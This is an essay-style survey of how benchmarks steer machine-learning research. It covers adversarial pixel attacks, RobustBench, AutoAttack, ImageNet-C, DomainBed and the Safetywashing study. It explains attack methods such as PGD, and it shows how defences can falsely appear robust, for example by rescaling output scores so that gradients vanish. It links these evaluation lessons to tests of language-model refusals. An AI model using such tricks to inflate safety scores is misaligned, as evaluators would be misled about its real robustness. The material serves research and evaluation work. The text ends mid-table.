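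One finding counts against the idea that a problem's importance alone explains both its benchmarks and the papers about it. In related work, members of the same group asked clinicians which tasks they most wanted AI to take over, and compared the answers with the available clinical datasets. The most urgent requests included help with documentation and administration, which had no benchmarks. In medicine, at least, the need for a tool was not enough to produce a benchmark for it, though what matters to clinicians may not matter to machine-learning researchers.

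Neither set of counts can show what the researchers would have studied without the benchmark, because both track papers by researchers who had already chosen a dataset. Someone who switched from a question without a benchmark to one with a benchmark would appear only as another user of that benchmark.

### Two turning points in the history of AI

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks helped turn AI from a field with many competing ideas into an "epistemic monoculture" devoted to ever larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

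Their account begins with the speech recognition contests that DARPA organised in the 1980s. The first, in 1987, had two entrants: a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that learns from examples which sounds and words tend to follow one another. It won narrowly, then won by a clear margin the following year, when five more teams joined. Researchers had known about hidden Markov models since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", but the contests persuaded people after years of argument had failed to.

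DARPA also chose the tasks and gave the winner a grant, so researchers may have chosen their work for the funding. But DARPA had funded AI generously before it used benchmarks, and that money had not made researchers agree on a method. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million with few conditions, and for decades it supported rival schools of AI that never settled their disagreements. This is a reason to think that the contests had an effect apart from the funding, although computers had also become faster by 1987, which helped statistical methods most.

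Benchmarks did not narrow the field immediately. According to Koch and Peterson, machine learning was highly varied in the 1990s and 2000s, and decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had supporters. Researchers would consider any approach that scored well, even though they still disagreed about what intelligence was. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than the score. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Later papers mostly replaced these graphs with tables of accuracy scores.

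The second turning point came in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with over 10% lower error than any rival. Koch and Peterson searched their 90,000 papers for keywords related to five approaches to AI and estimated when the publication rate for each changed. The number of deep learning papers began to increase rapidly in 2013, while research on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank.

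The timing suggests that the competition mattered, but ImageNet had existed since 2009, and the boom came just after AlexNet's dramatic win. AlexNet needed graphics chips to win, and its basic design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989. ImageNet also supplied over a million labelled images for training, so it may have helped neural networks more as a source of data than as a test. We do not know how much later the boom would have come if ImageNet's creators had released the images without organising a contest.

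Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks deep learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance without striking results on a familiar benchmark. He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, which only such results could begin to remove. He knows the field well, but he is still guessing about what would have happened without them.

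This history is also limited as evidence about which problems researchers choose, because the keywords identify methods. Someone who switched from support vector machines to neural networks in 2013 may have kept classifying photographs. The jump is therefore fairly good evidence that a benchmark result can change how researchers approach a problem, but much weaker evidence that it changes which problems they study.

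Koch and Peterson suggest that researchers converged on one method partly because of how their work was reviewed. If reviewers value a record score above everything else, the safest way to build a career is to make small improvements to the current best system. They also attribute much of the convergence to technology companies, which had the computers and data that large networks needed. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled. Because it was hard to understand how the networks worked, it also became harder to judge them by anything except their scores. If so, the boom in deep learning partly explains why benchmarks became so dominant.

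### What researchers say

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. A doctoral student developing medical benchmarks said that a public dataset "attracts technical people to work on that problem". The leader of an AI team said that an academic paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. Another researcher said the goal in academia is simply to push the number higher.

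The student's remark is the most direct support for the claim that benchmarks change which topics people study. But the student was describing other people's behaviour and, as a developer of benchmarks, had some reason to believe that benchmarks work. The team leader's remark is about publication, and it agrees with the complaint in *Position*, a 2026 paper on the role of ideas in machine learning, that the field often judges work by benchmark numbers. The remark is also an exaggeration, since the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks was published without claiming a record.

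People who worked on products and policy relied less on benchmarks. A bad score could keep them from releasing a model, but a good one was rarely enough reason to release it. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark. Perhaps academics pay more attention to scores because their careers depend on them. Academics may also need only a ranking, while a company needs to know whether its model is good enough.

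The interviewers asked what benchmarks were for and how participants chose between them, but not how participants had chosen their research problems. A study of that question could compare researchers' grant applications with their later papers to see whether many had proposed to work on problems that had no benchmark and then moved to ones with new benchmarks. Interviewers could then ask them about the change.

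### Searching under the streetlight

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that his field favours tractable problems over important ones, like the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Interpretability is an obvious target for this criticism, because a researcher can finish a project in a few months and have real work to show for it, even if it brings nobody closer to controlling an AI system much more intelligent than people.

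One reply to Wentworth is that interpretability is popular because its projects are well scoped and give quick feedback, while many other alignment problems lack these qualities and are miserable to work on. This explanation does not assume bad motives, but it also does not contradict Wentworth, because people who accept it can still believe that more researchers should take on the difficult problems.

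A stronger defence is that easy problems prepare researchers for harder ones by letting them learn skills and build tools. Sometimes a simple experiment also gives a strange result that turns out to matter. Critics answer that researchers keep postponing the harder problems, and that methods for finding familiar concepts in a model may fail when the model has concepts that people lack. I think both sides could be right about different projects, so evidence about when researchers move on to harder problems would help.

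A benchmark is built to make a problem more convenient to work on, so the different explanations lead to different predictions about how researchers will respond to a new one. Suppose a group releases a benchmark for predicting which requests will make a new model give dangerous advice. If researchers mainly want a score that reviewers will respect, they will work on it even if each entry takes a month to evaluate. If they mainly want quick feedback, a slow benchmark will attract few of them, and a fast experimental tool without a leaderboard would work just as well. If Wentworth is right that the problem's importance makes little difference, an equally convenient benchmark for a trivial problem will attract about as many researchers.

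If the organisers of a popular leaderboard closed it, researchers who wanted a respected score would probably move to another one. Those who wanted quick feedback would probably keep using the test for as long as they could run it on their own computers. On Wentworth's view, the people who left would go to the next convenient problem, so the important and difficult ones would gain nothing. Researchers who cared about the problem itself would probably keep working on it and perhaps build a replacement leaderboard.

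A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer separate good methods from better ones, which is close to closing it. Ott and colleagues found that many language benchmarks produced no new records from 2019 onwards. Yet none of the established language tasks stopped producing records, and researchers often replaced an old benchmark with a harder one. This suggests that interest in a task can outlast a particular test. We can't tell from this whether researchers stayed because they cared about the task or because the new benchmark gave them another number to improve.

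### What follows for interpretability and robustness

None of these studies asked interpretability or robustness researchers why they chose their problems, but their habits resemble those of machine learning researchers in general. Entries on RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust image classifiers, are concentrated on a few kinds of attack, circuit researchers often reuse the same tasks, and sparse autoencoder researchers have a default metric. These habits are compatible with every motive discussed above.

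Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in 2022, and the MIB leaderboards followed in 2025, so the leaderboards cannot have caused the work on IOI in between. Researchers may have chosen IOI because it was a ready-made task with published results, which fits the reasons Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave for choosing it. In circuit research, then, the first influence to look for is the example set by an early paper. The leaderboards may have strengthened an existing habit.

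MIB also makes a proper comparison possible. Someone could list the tasks it includes and similar tasks it leaves out, then count all the circuit papers on each group before and after 2025, whether or not they report a MIB score. If work on the included tasks grew no faster, the leaderboards probably changed how researchers reported their results more than what they studied. If it did grow faster, the next step would be to find out whether the additional researchers were new to interpretability or had moved away from harder questions, which would be much worse for the field.

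## How did small pixel changes become the standard robustness problem?

Circuit researchers were already using indirect object identification when the MIB leaderboards appeared. Robustness research on images has a similar but longer history, which began with a discovery unrelated to attackers.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what neural networks learn. They expected a good classifier to ignore tiny changes to an image, since a tiny change cannot turn a car into something else. To check, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label:

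minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where every pixel value of x + r has to stay between 0 and 1. They managed to fool every network they studied on every image they tried. In one set of altered pictures, AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise did far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits covered with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never did. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

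### From the smallest change to a fixed limit

The symbol ‖r‖₂ stands for the l_2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Later work more often used the l_∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Both are l_p norms.

The most common limit in this research is an l_∞ norm of 8/255. If a pixel has a red value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may move it anywhere between 112 and 128, and may also move every other colour value in the image by up to 8. An image in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so the attacker can change 3,072 values at once. An l_2 limit instead caps the combined size of all the changes. With the common limit of 0.5, an attacker could move one colour value by 127 steps and leave the rest alone, or move all 3,072 by about two steps each.

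Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem round in 2014 by fixing the size of the change, and later researchers wrote the attacker's task as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

where δ is the change, y is the correct label, ε is the limit and L is a loss that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. Robust accuracy is the share of n test images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit:

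R(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all δ such that ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so a single successful δ is enough to lose the image.

A small enough change to an image leaves its correct label the same, so under this definition any labelled dataset can serve as a robustness test, with the existing labels as the correct answers. Goodfellow later co-wrote a paper explaining that he and his colleagues meant the l_p problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

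The score depends heavily on the limit on pixel changes. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with a standard defence had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255 and 22% at 16/255. Researchers chose 8/255 because they thought no change of that size would alter the correct label, and did not base it on what real attackers had done.

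### Who would attack this way?

By 2018, many papers presented defences against small pixel changes as a contribution to security. Gilmer et al. (2018) surveyed these papers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found that well over fifty followed the same rules. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it only within an l_p limit. Many also suggested that such attacks are dangerous because people cannot see the changes.

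Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that left the result indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will accept a cropped picture. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Subtle changes might help some attackers avoid detection for longer, but they could still use a more obvious change if a subtle one failed.

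The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Signs also fall over by themselves, so the car's designers must handle missing signs whether or not anyone attacks the classifier.

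Even when an attacker wants to be subtle, l_p norms are a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white areas is shifted by one pixel, most people would see no difference, but a line of pixels along the edge goes from white to black. Those values change by 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8. Raising the limit to allow the shift would also allow changes that ruin the picture. Of two images at the same l_2 distance from an original, one can look nearly perfect and the other badly damaged.

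Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection the standard rules give against a less restricted attacker. They attacked the best defence for the MNIST digits, which nobody had broken within its l_∞ limit, by changing only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across each image at a random angle, and half the time they caused an error within six attempts.

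In the crudest attack in their paper, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this easier because they raised the error rate on unaltered images. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much this matters. In a subsection under his own name, he argues that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step attack he helped to invent finds errors in most undefended models very reliably. He thinks designers should weigh ordinary errors against attacks according to how often they expect attacks.

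Small perturbations could still matter for security, and the critique's authors say that a realistic case might turn up. One can also reply that an attacker who may do anything may make a tiny change, so a system that resists every attack must resist this one. But nobody has such a system. Someone choosing which weakness to fix first should know which ones attackers are likely to use, and the standard rules don't identify those.

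### Why so many defences failed

Gilmer and colleagues also doubted the reported scores. Three earlier studies had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Such overestimates are possible because nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, a better one would make the network misclassify some of those images, so the measured figure can only be too high.

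The usual attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pushes any value that has left the allowed range back to the boundary, and repeats. For an l_∞ limit, one step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y) ),

where η is the step size and P does the pushing back. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified several ways in which this can go wrong. A fixed step size may be too large or too small for a particular network, and running the attack for longer does not necessarily help.

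A less obvious problem comes from the loss PGD normally uses, cross-entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When p is almost exactly 1, the slope of this loss is almost exactly 0, and a computer may round it to 0. The attack then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 would push p towards 1 without changing its decisions, so the network would look much harder to attack but be just as easy to fool. Similarly, the slopes of one published CIFAR-10 defence vanished for nearly every pixel until Croce and Hein divided the output scores by a constant, after which the same attack did far better.

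Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures without any tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

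Two defences published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 turned out to have a robust accuracy below 0.3%. A researcher who had built on either defence would have wasted the effort, as would one who had abandoned a sound idea because it scored below their published accuracy.

### What the leaderboard fixed

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this evaluation into a public leaderboard. Earlier papers had used different attacks and settings, so readers could not tell whether a defence with 55% accuracy under attack was better than one with 50%. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on every model with the same limit on pixel changes. They also accept results from outsiders who design an attack for a particular model, and they list the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

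To keep the leaderboard's scores reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude defences that behave randomly, run an optimisation procedure while classifying, or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere. These defences often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, since some of the excluded ideas may be good.

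Even with these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. One paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its model. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, yet it had done much better than the attacks with full access, which was a sign that 18.5% was too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens.

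A more recent case shows how a fixed test can mislead people about progress. In June 2024, the MeanSparse paper added a technique of the same name to some of the best models on the leaderboard and appeared to set new records. The technique raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. A later attack designed to get around MeanSparse reduced that score to 73.10%, so the model was no better than before and perhaps slightly worse. The supposed improvement also disappeared for a second CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench and for one in its ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. RobustBench publishes the corrected figures, so its readers can see these reversals, which they could not have done with fifty separate papers.

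### How far the scores rose

The best-known early defence on the list, from a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It uses adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with digits. The best model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% in November 2020 and 73.71% in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 73.71% model first in June. That model dates from 2024, and no model on the list is newer.

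One group measured both ends of the rise of almost 30 points in the same way, so the two scores are comparable, but the cause of the rise is less clear. The leading model is a much larger network than Madry's, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. Among entries that use Madry's network design and no extra images, the best scores 58.04%. Better training methods therefore account for about 14 points, while the other 16 came with bigger networks or more data. Nearly all the top models still rely on some form of adversarial training.

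The leading model also still fails on more than a quarter of the test images, under changes that most people would barely see. The toy problem remains unsolved on images of 32 × 32 pixels after more than a decade of work.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robustness papers usually report how well a defended model does on unaltered images, but seldom how well an undefended one would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this difference for the 186 models in four of RobustBench's rankings. It compares each with the best undefended model on record and, where one was available, with an undefended model of the same design.

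| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The gap to the best ordinary model, between 7.7 and 29.5 points, overstates the loss due to robustness, because the best ordinary models often also use better designs. The last column is a fairer comparison but covers fewer models, because Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186. For most of the others, Bunzel used a related design, and the table leaves those comparisons out.

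Some of his figure captions contradict his tables. In one caption, he puts every robust model in the first row below 64% on unaltered images, but his tables give an average of 87.49%, which is consistent with the leaderboard, where many models score above 90%. He also reports the highest robust accuracy as 75.28%, but that is the MeanSparse figure from before the stronger attack. Neither mistake affects the gaps in the table.

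Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share q of all images come from attackers who obey the l_∞ limit, and that an ordinary model gets every one of those wrong. If the robust model loses g points on unaltered images and has a robust accuracy of r, it makes fewer errors overall when

q > g / (g + r).

The current leader is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model and has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, so it is the better choice if more than about 7% of images come from such attackers. For the average model in the first row, the threshold is 18%. A company that loses far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary mistake could accept a lower threshold. But if the attackers use stickers or rotated pictures, r may be close to zero, and the company would then give up accuracy for almost no protection.

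### Did the leaderboard make researchers choose this problem?

Of the 186 RobustBench models Bunzel counted, 166 use an l_∞ limit, and more than half are for CIFAR-10 with an l_∞ limit of 8/255. These counts are not enough to conclude that RobustBench drew researchers to the problem, because its catalogue is not a random sample of robustness research. Its maintainers began with the settings that researchers already studied most, they exclude some defences, and one paper may supply several models. By RobustBench's estimate, there are over 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and most have no entry.

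The dates also show that RobustBench did not make small pixel changes the standard problem. It opened in October 2020, but Gilmer and colleagues had found the same rules in well over fifty papers by July 2018. Of the 45 robust models on its list that November, only nine came from papers dated October or November, and the rest were already public. About 22 of the 30 points of improvement since Madry's model had also happened by then. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 may have attracted some people earlier, but they too came after Goodfellow and colleagues set the pattern in 2014.

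Croce and colleagues write that they took RobustBench's limits on pixel changes from the existing literature. The leaderboard may therefore have strengthened the habit of using these limits, but it cannot have started it.

RobustBench ranks models separately for l_∞ and l_2 changes, using the same website, images and software. Comparing the two rankings gives some evidence of how much RobustBench strengthened the habit of studying l_∞ changes. In November 2020, the l_∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 had 45 robust models and the l_2 ranking had 8. By 2026 they had 98 and 20. The ratio hardly changed, which suggests that a convenient leaderboard was not enough to attract researchers to l_2 changes, and that they mostly continued the work they had been doing before. This is only a rough test, because the maintainers' choices about which models to add may have affected the numbers. It also cannot show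 whether the two rankings together drew researchers away from problems with no ranking, such as attacks with stickers or rotated images.

Researchers still use the l_∞ limit of 8/255, even though RobustBench no longer receives a steady stream of new entries. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 by default and reports AutoAttack results, as a reviewer would expect. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that testing with several norms reveals failures that testing with one norm misses, yet its ten test models all come from the l_∞ ranking at 8/255. Researchers have to test a new defence at the common limit to compare it with older ones, and every paper that does so gives the next group another reason to do the same. This would have happened without a leaderboard too, but RobustBench made the comparison easier and more trustworthy.

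But the case for influence is stronger if we count the rule itself as a benchmark. Researchers had studied spam filters and malware detectors for years, with real attackers to learn from, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the work on small perturbations developed largely apart from that research. They think the number of l_p papers shows how much rules with a measurable score encourage follow-up work. The surprise of the original discovery probably mattered too, as did how little compute experiments on small images needed. Still, much of the field started from a problem that could be scored automatically, although a field mainly concerned with security would have had good reasons to start from spam.

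### What the toy problem taught

Much of the criticism is weaker if the aim is to understand neural networks rather than protect them. Gilmer and colleagues say so themselves, and suggest that researchers present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning. Goodfellow says in a footnote that such work can be useful basic research that later benefits security.

The discovery changed what people believed about learned features. A classifier can have excellent test scores without having learned what Goodfellow and colleagues called "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Because images altered to fool one network also fool networks trained on different examples, the explanation must lie partly in what such networks have in common. Mathematicians are still studying the weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats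 it as a theoretical question about a whole class of networks.

The 2013 paper also contained a result about interpretability. Researchers had been interpreting single units in a network by finding the images that activate them most, such as digits with a particular stroke. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units and found that the images for each combination had just as much in common. A unit that seems to represent a stroke may therefore be no more meaningful than a random combination of units. They found this by comparing the units with a simple baseline, which didn't require a leaderboard.

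RobustBench has also been useful to science as a collection of models that anyone can download. Croce and colleagues used it to show that most robust models are too unsure of their answers. They also found that adversarial images made for robust models rarely fool ordinary ones, although images made for ordinary models often fool robust ones. Robustness was unusually poor for deer and varied a lot between categories, which an average score would hide.

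The most useful lessons may be about evaluation. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless someone has tried hard to design it for that defence. If a model seems more robust against an attacker who knows more about it, the test is probably broken, since the better-informed attacker could always ignore the extra information. These lessons hold whether or not the 8/255 limit on pixel changes matters in practice, and they apply equally to tests of whether language models refuse dangerous requests.

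People still disagree about Goodfellow's hope that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it had not, because the best defences essentially trained on the metric and failed against other kinds of attack. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also did better on blurred and otherwise degraded photographs. Both findings could be right, because the more robust models were often better on ordinary images too. Being better on ordinary images would help with a blurred photograph, but it would do little against an attacker who can draw a line across the picture and try again.

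## Do robustness scores measure more than general capability?

A classifier that gets better at recognising ordinary photographs usually gets better at recognising blurred ones too, which makes a rise in a robustness score hard to interpret. Suppose an old classifier correctly labels 70% of ordinary photographs and 40% of foggy ones, and a new one correctly labels 80% and 50%. A paper on the new classifier could truthfully report a gain of ten points on a robustness test. But fog lowers both classifiers' accuracy by 30 points, so whatever made the new one better on ordinary photographs could account for the whole gain.

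### Measuring the damage from corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) dealt with this problem in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* when they created ImageNet-C. They used software to corrupt ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, such as noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are the same for every classifier, so the test measures average performance in bad conditions, while RobustBench measures worst-case performance within a limit.

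Some corruptions do more harm than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet. If E_{s,c} is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), on a scale where AlexNet has 100 and lower is better. Because the mCE also falls when a classifier simply becomes more accurate, they added a relative version that first subtracts the error rate on clean images:

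Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

If the old classifier in the fog example replaces AlexNet as the baseline, the new classifier has a corruption error of 50/60, or 83%. Its relative corruption error is 30/30, or 100%, which means no improvement on that measure.

| Network | Error on ordinary images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
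| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet but a slightly worse relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE between the two. But DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and fewer on corrupted ones, which a general gain in accuracy cannot explain.

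The relative measure should be read alongside the ordinary error rate, because a classifier that guesses at random is no less accurate on corrupted images and so would get a perfect relative score of 0.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a defence against pixel attacks. Other researchers had already broken the defence, but it still made a network's predictions about 40% less likely to flip as an image was gradually changed, for example by tilting or blurring it. Someone who judged the defence only by its intended benchmark would have missed this benefit.

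### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Subtracting the clean error assumes that corruption should add as many points of error to an accurate classifier as to an inaccurate one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead measured how accuracy on shifted data usually changes as accuracy on the original test set rises. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and concentrated on natural distribution shifts, in which the photographs are unaltered but come from a different collection. One was ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues had built.

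They first plotted 78 models that nobody had trained for robustness, with accuracy on the ordinary test along one axis and accuracy on the new test along the other. After they rescaled the axes, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line for ImageNetV2. If β(x) is the accuracy on the new test that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is its vertical distance from the line:

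ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

In an example from the paper, one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new test, but if the line predicts 70% for the first and 81% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second has −5.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests but leaves the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test from applying the technique to a given model. Models with adversarial training, the usual defence on RobustBench, were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test that scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average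 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version.

Most robustness techniques gave no benefit on new collections of photographs beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for l_p attacks the correlation was −0.05. The better results on degraded photographs that Croce and colleagues found on RobustBench may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will perform on new, unaltered photographs.

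The main exception was training on far more data, although it did not always help. Three designs trained on much larger datasets were between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line on the new photographs, while a model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Pixel defences also did well on one unusual test, a set of sculptures, paintings and other depictions of ImageNet's objects, where one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Taori and colleagues warn that the few natural shifts they tested cannot represent all the others, and that their results are no reason to stop studying attacks.

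### A baseline that caught up

In domain generalisation, a related field, a network might train on photographs, paintings and sketches and then have to classify cartoons. Researchers had invented dozens of algorithms for this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which simply trains on all the available images and minimises the average error.

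Earlier papers had used different networks and ways of choosing settings such as the learning rate. Some did not explain how they chose the settings, so they may have used the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test every algorithm under the same conditions, and trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average accuracy of 67.0% and the best specialized algorithm 67.2%. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three.

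Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, all of which also help on ordinary tests. The experiment means that many earlier reports of progress had compared a new method with a weak baseline. It doesn't prove the rival algorithms useless, since they might also improve with more tuning.

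Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that all the DomainBed datasets were worth working on. They pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few, and they suggested images from different hospitals as a more realistic problem. Later researchers kept using the datasets. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposed a method for doing well in nearly all domains instead of on average. The paper acknowledges that the DomainBed datasets it used have too few domains to test this, only four or six each. It still reports average scores on them, "in line with much recent work", but warns that averages can mislead. Here the benchmark influenced what the researchers reported, though evidently not which problem they wanted to solve.

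### How the Safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) extended the question from robustness to AI safety benchmarks in general. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-C, had the idea for the study.

They began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

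Next they found the first principal component, the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from model to model. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Among the models whose scores the paper lists, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest (4.85) and a very small Qwen model scored lowest (−7.56).

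Finally, they compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so r is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

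For image classifiers, the capability score was ImageNet accuracy. The table gives some of the results, with all safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled an earlier network | 97.9% |
| | Pixel attack (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Robustness, language | ANLI, questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
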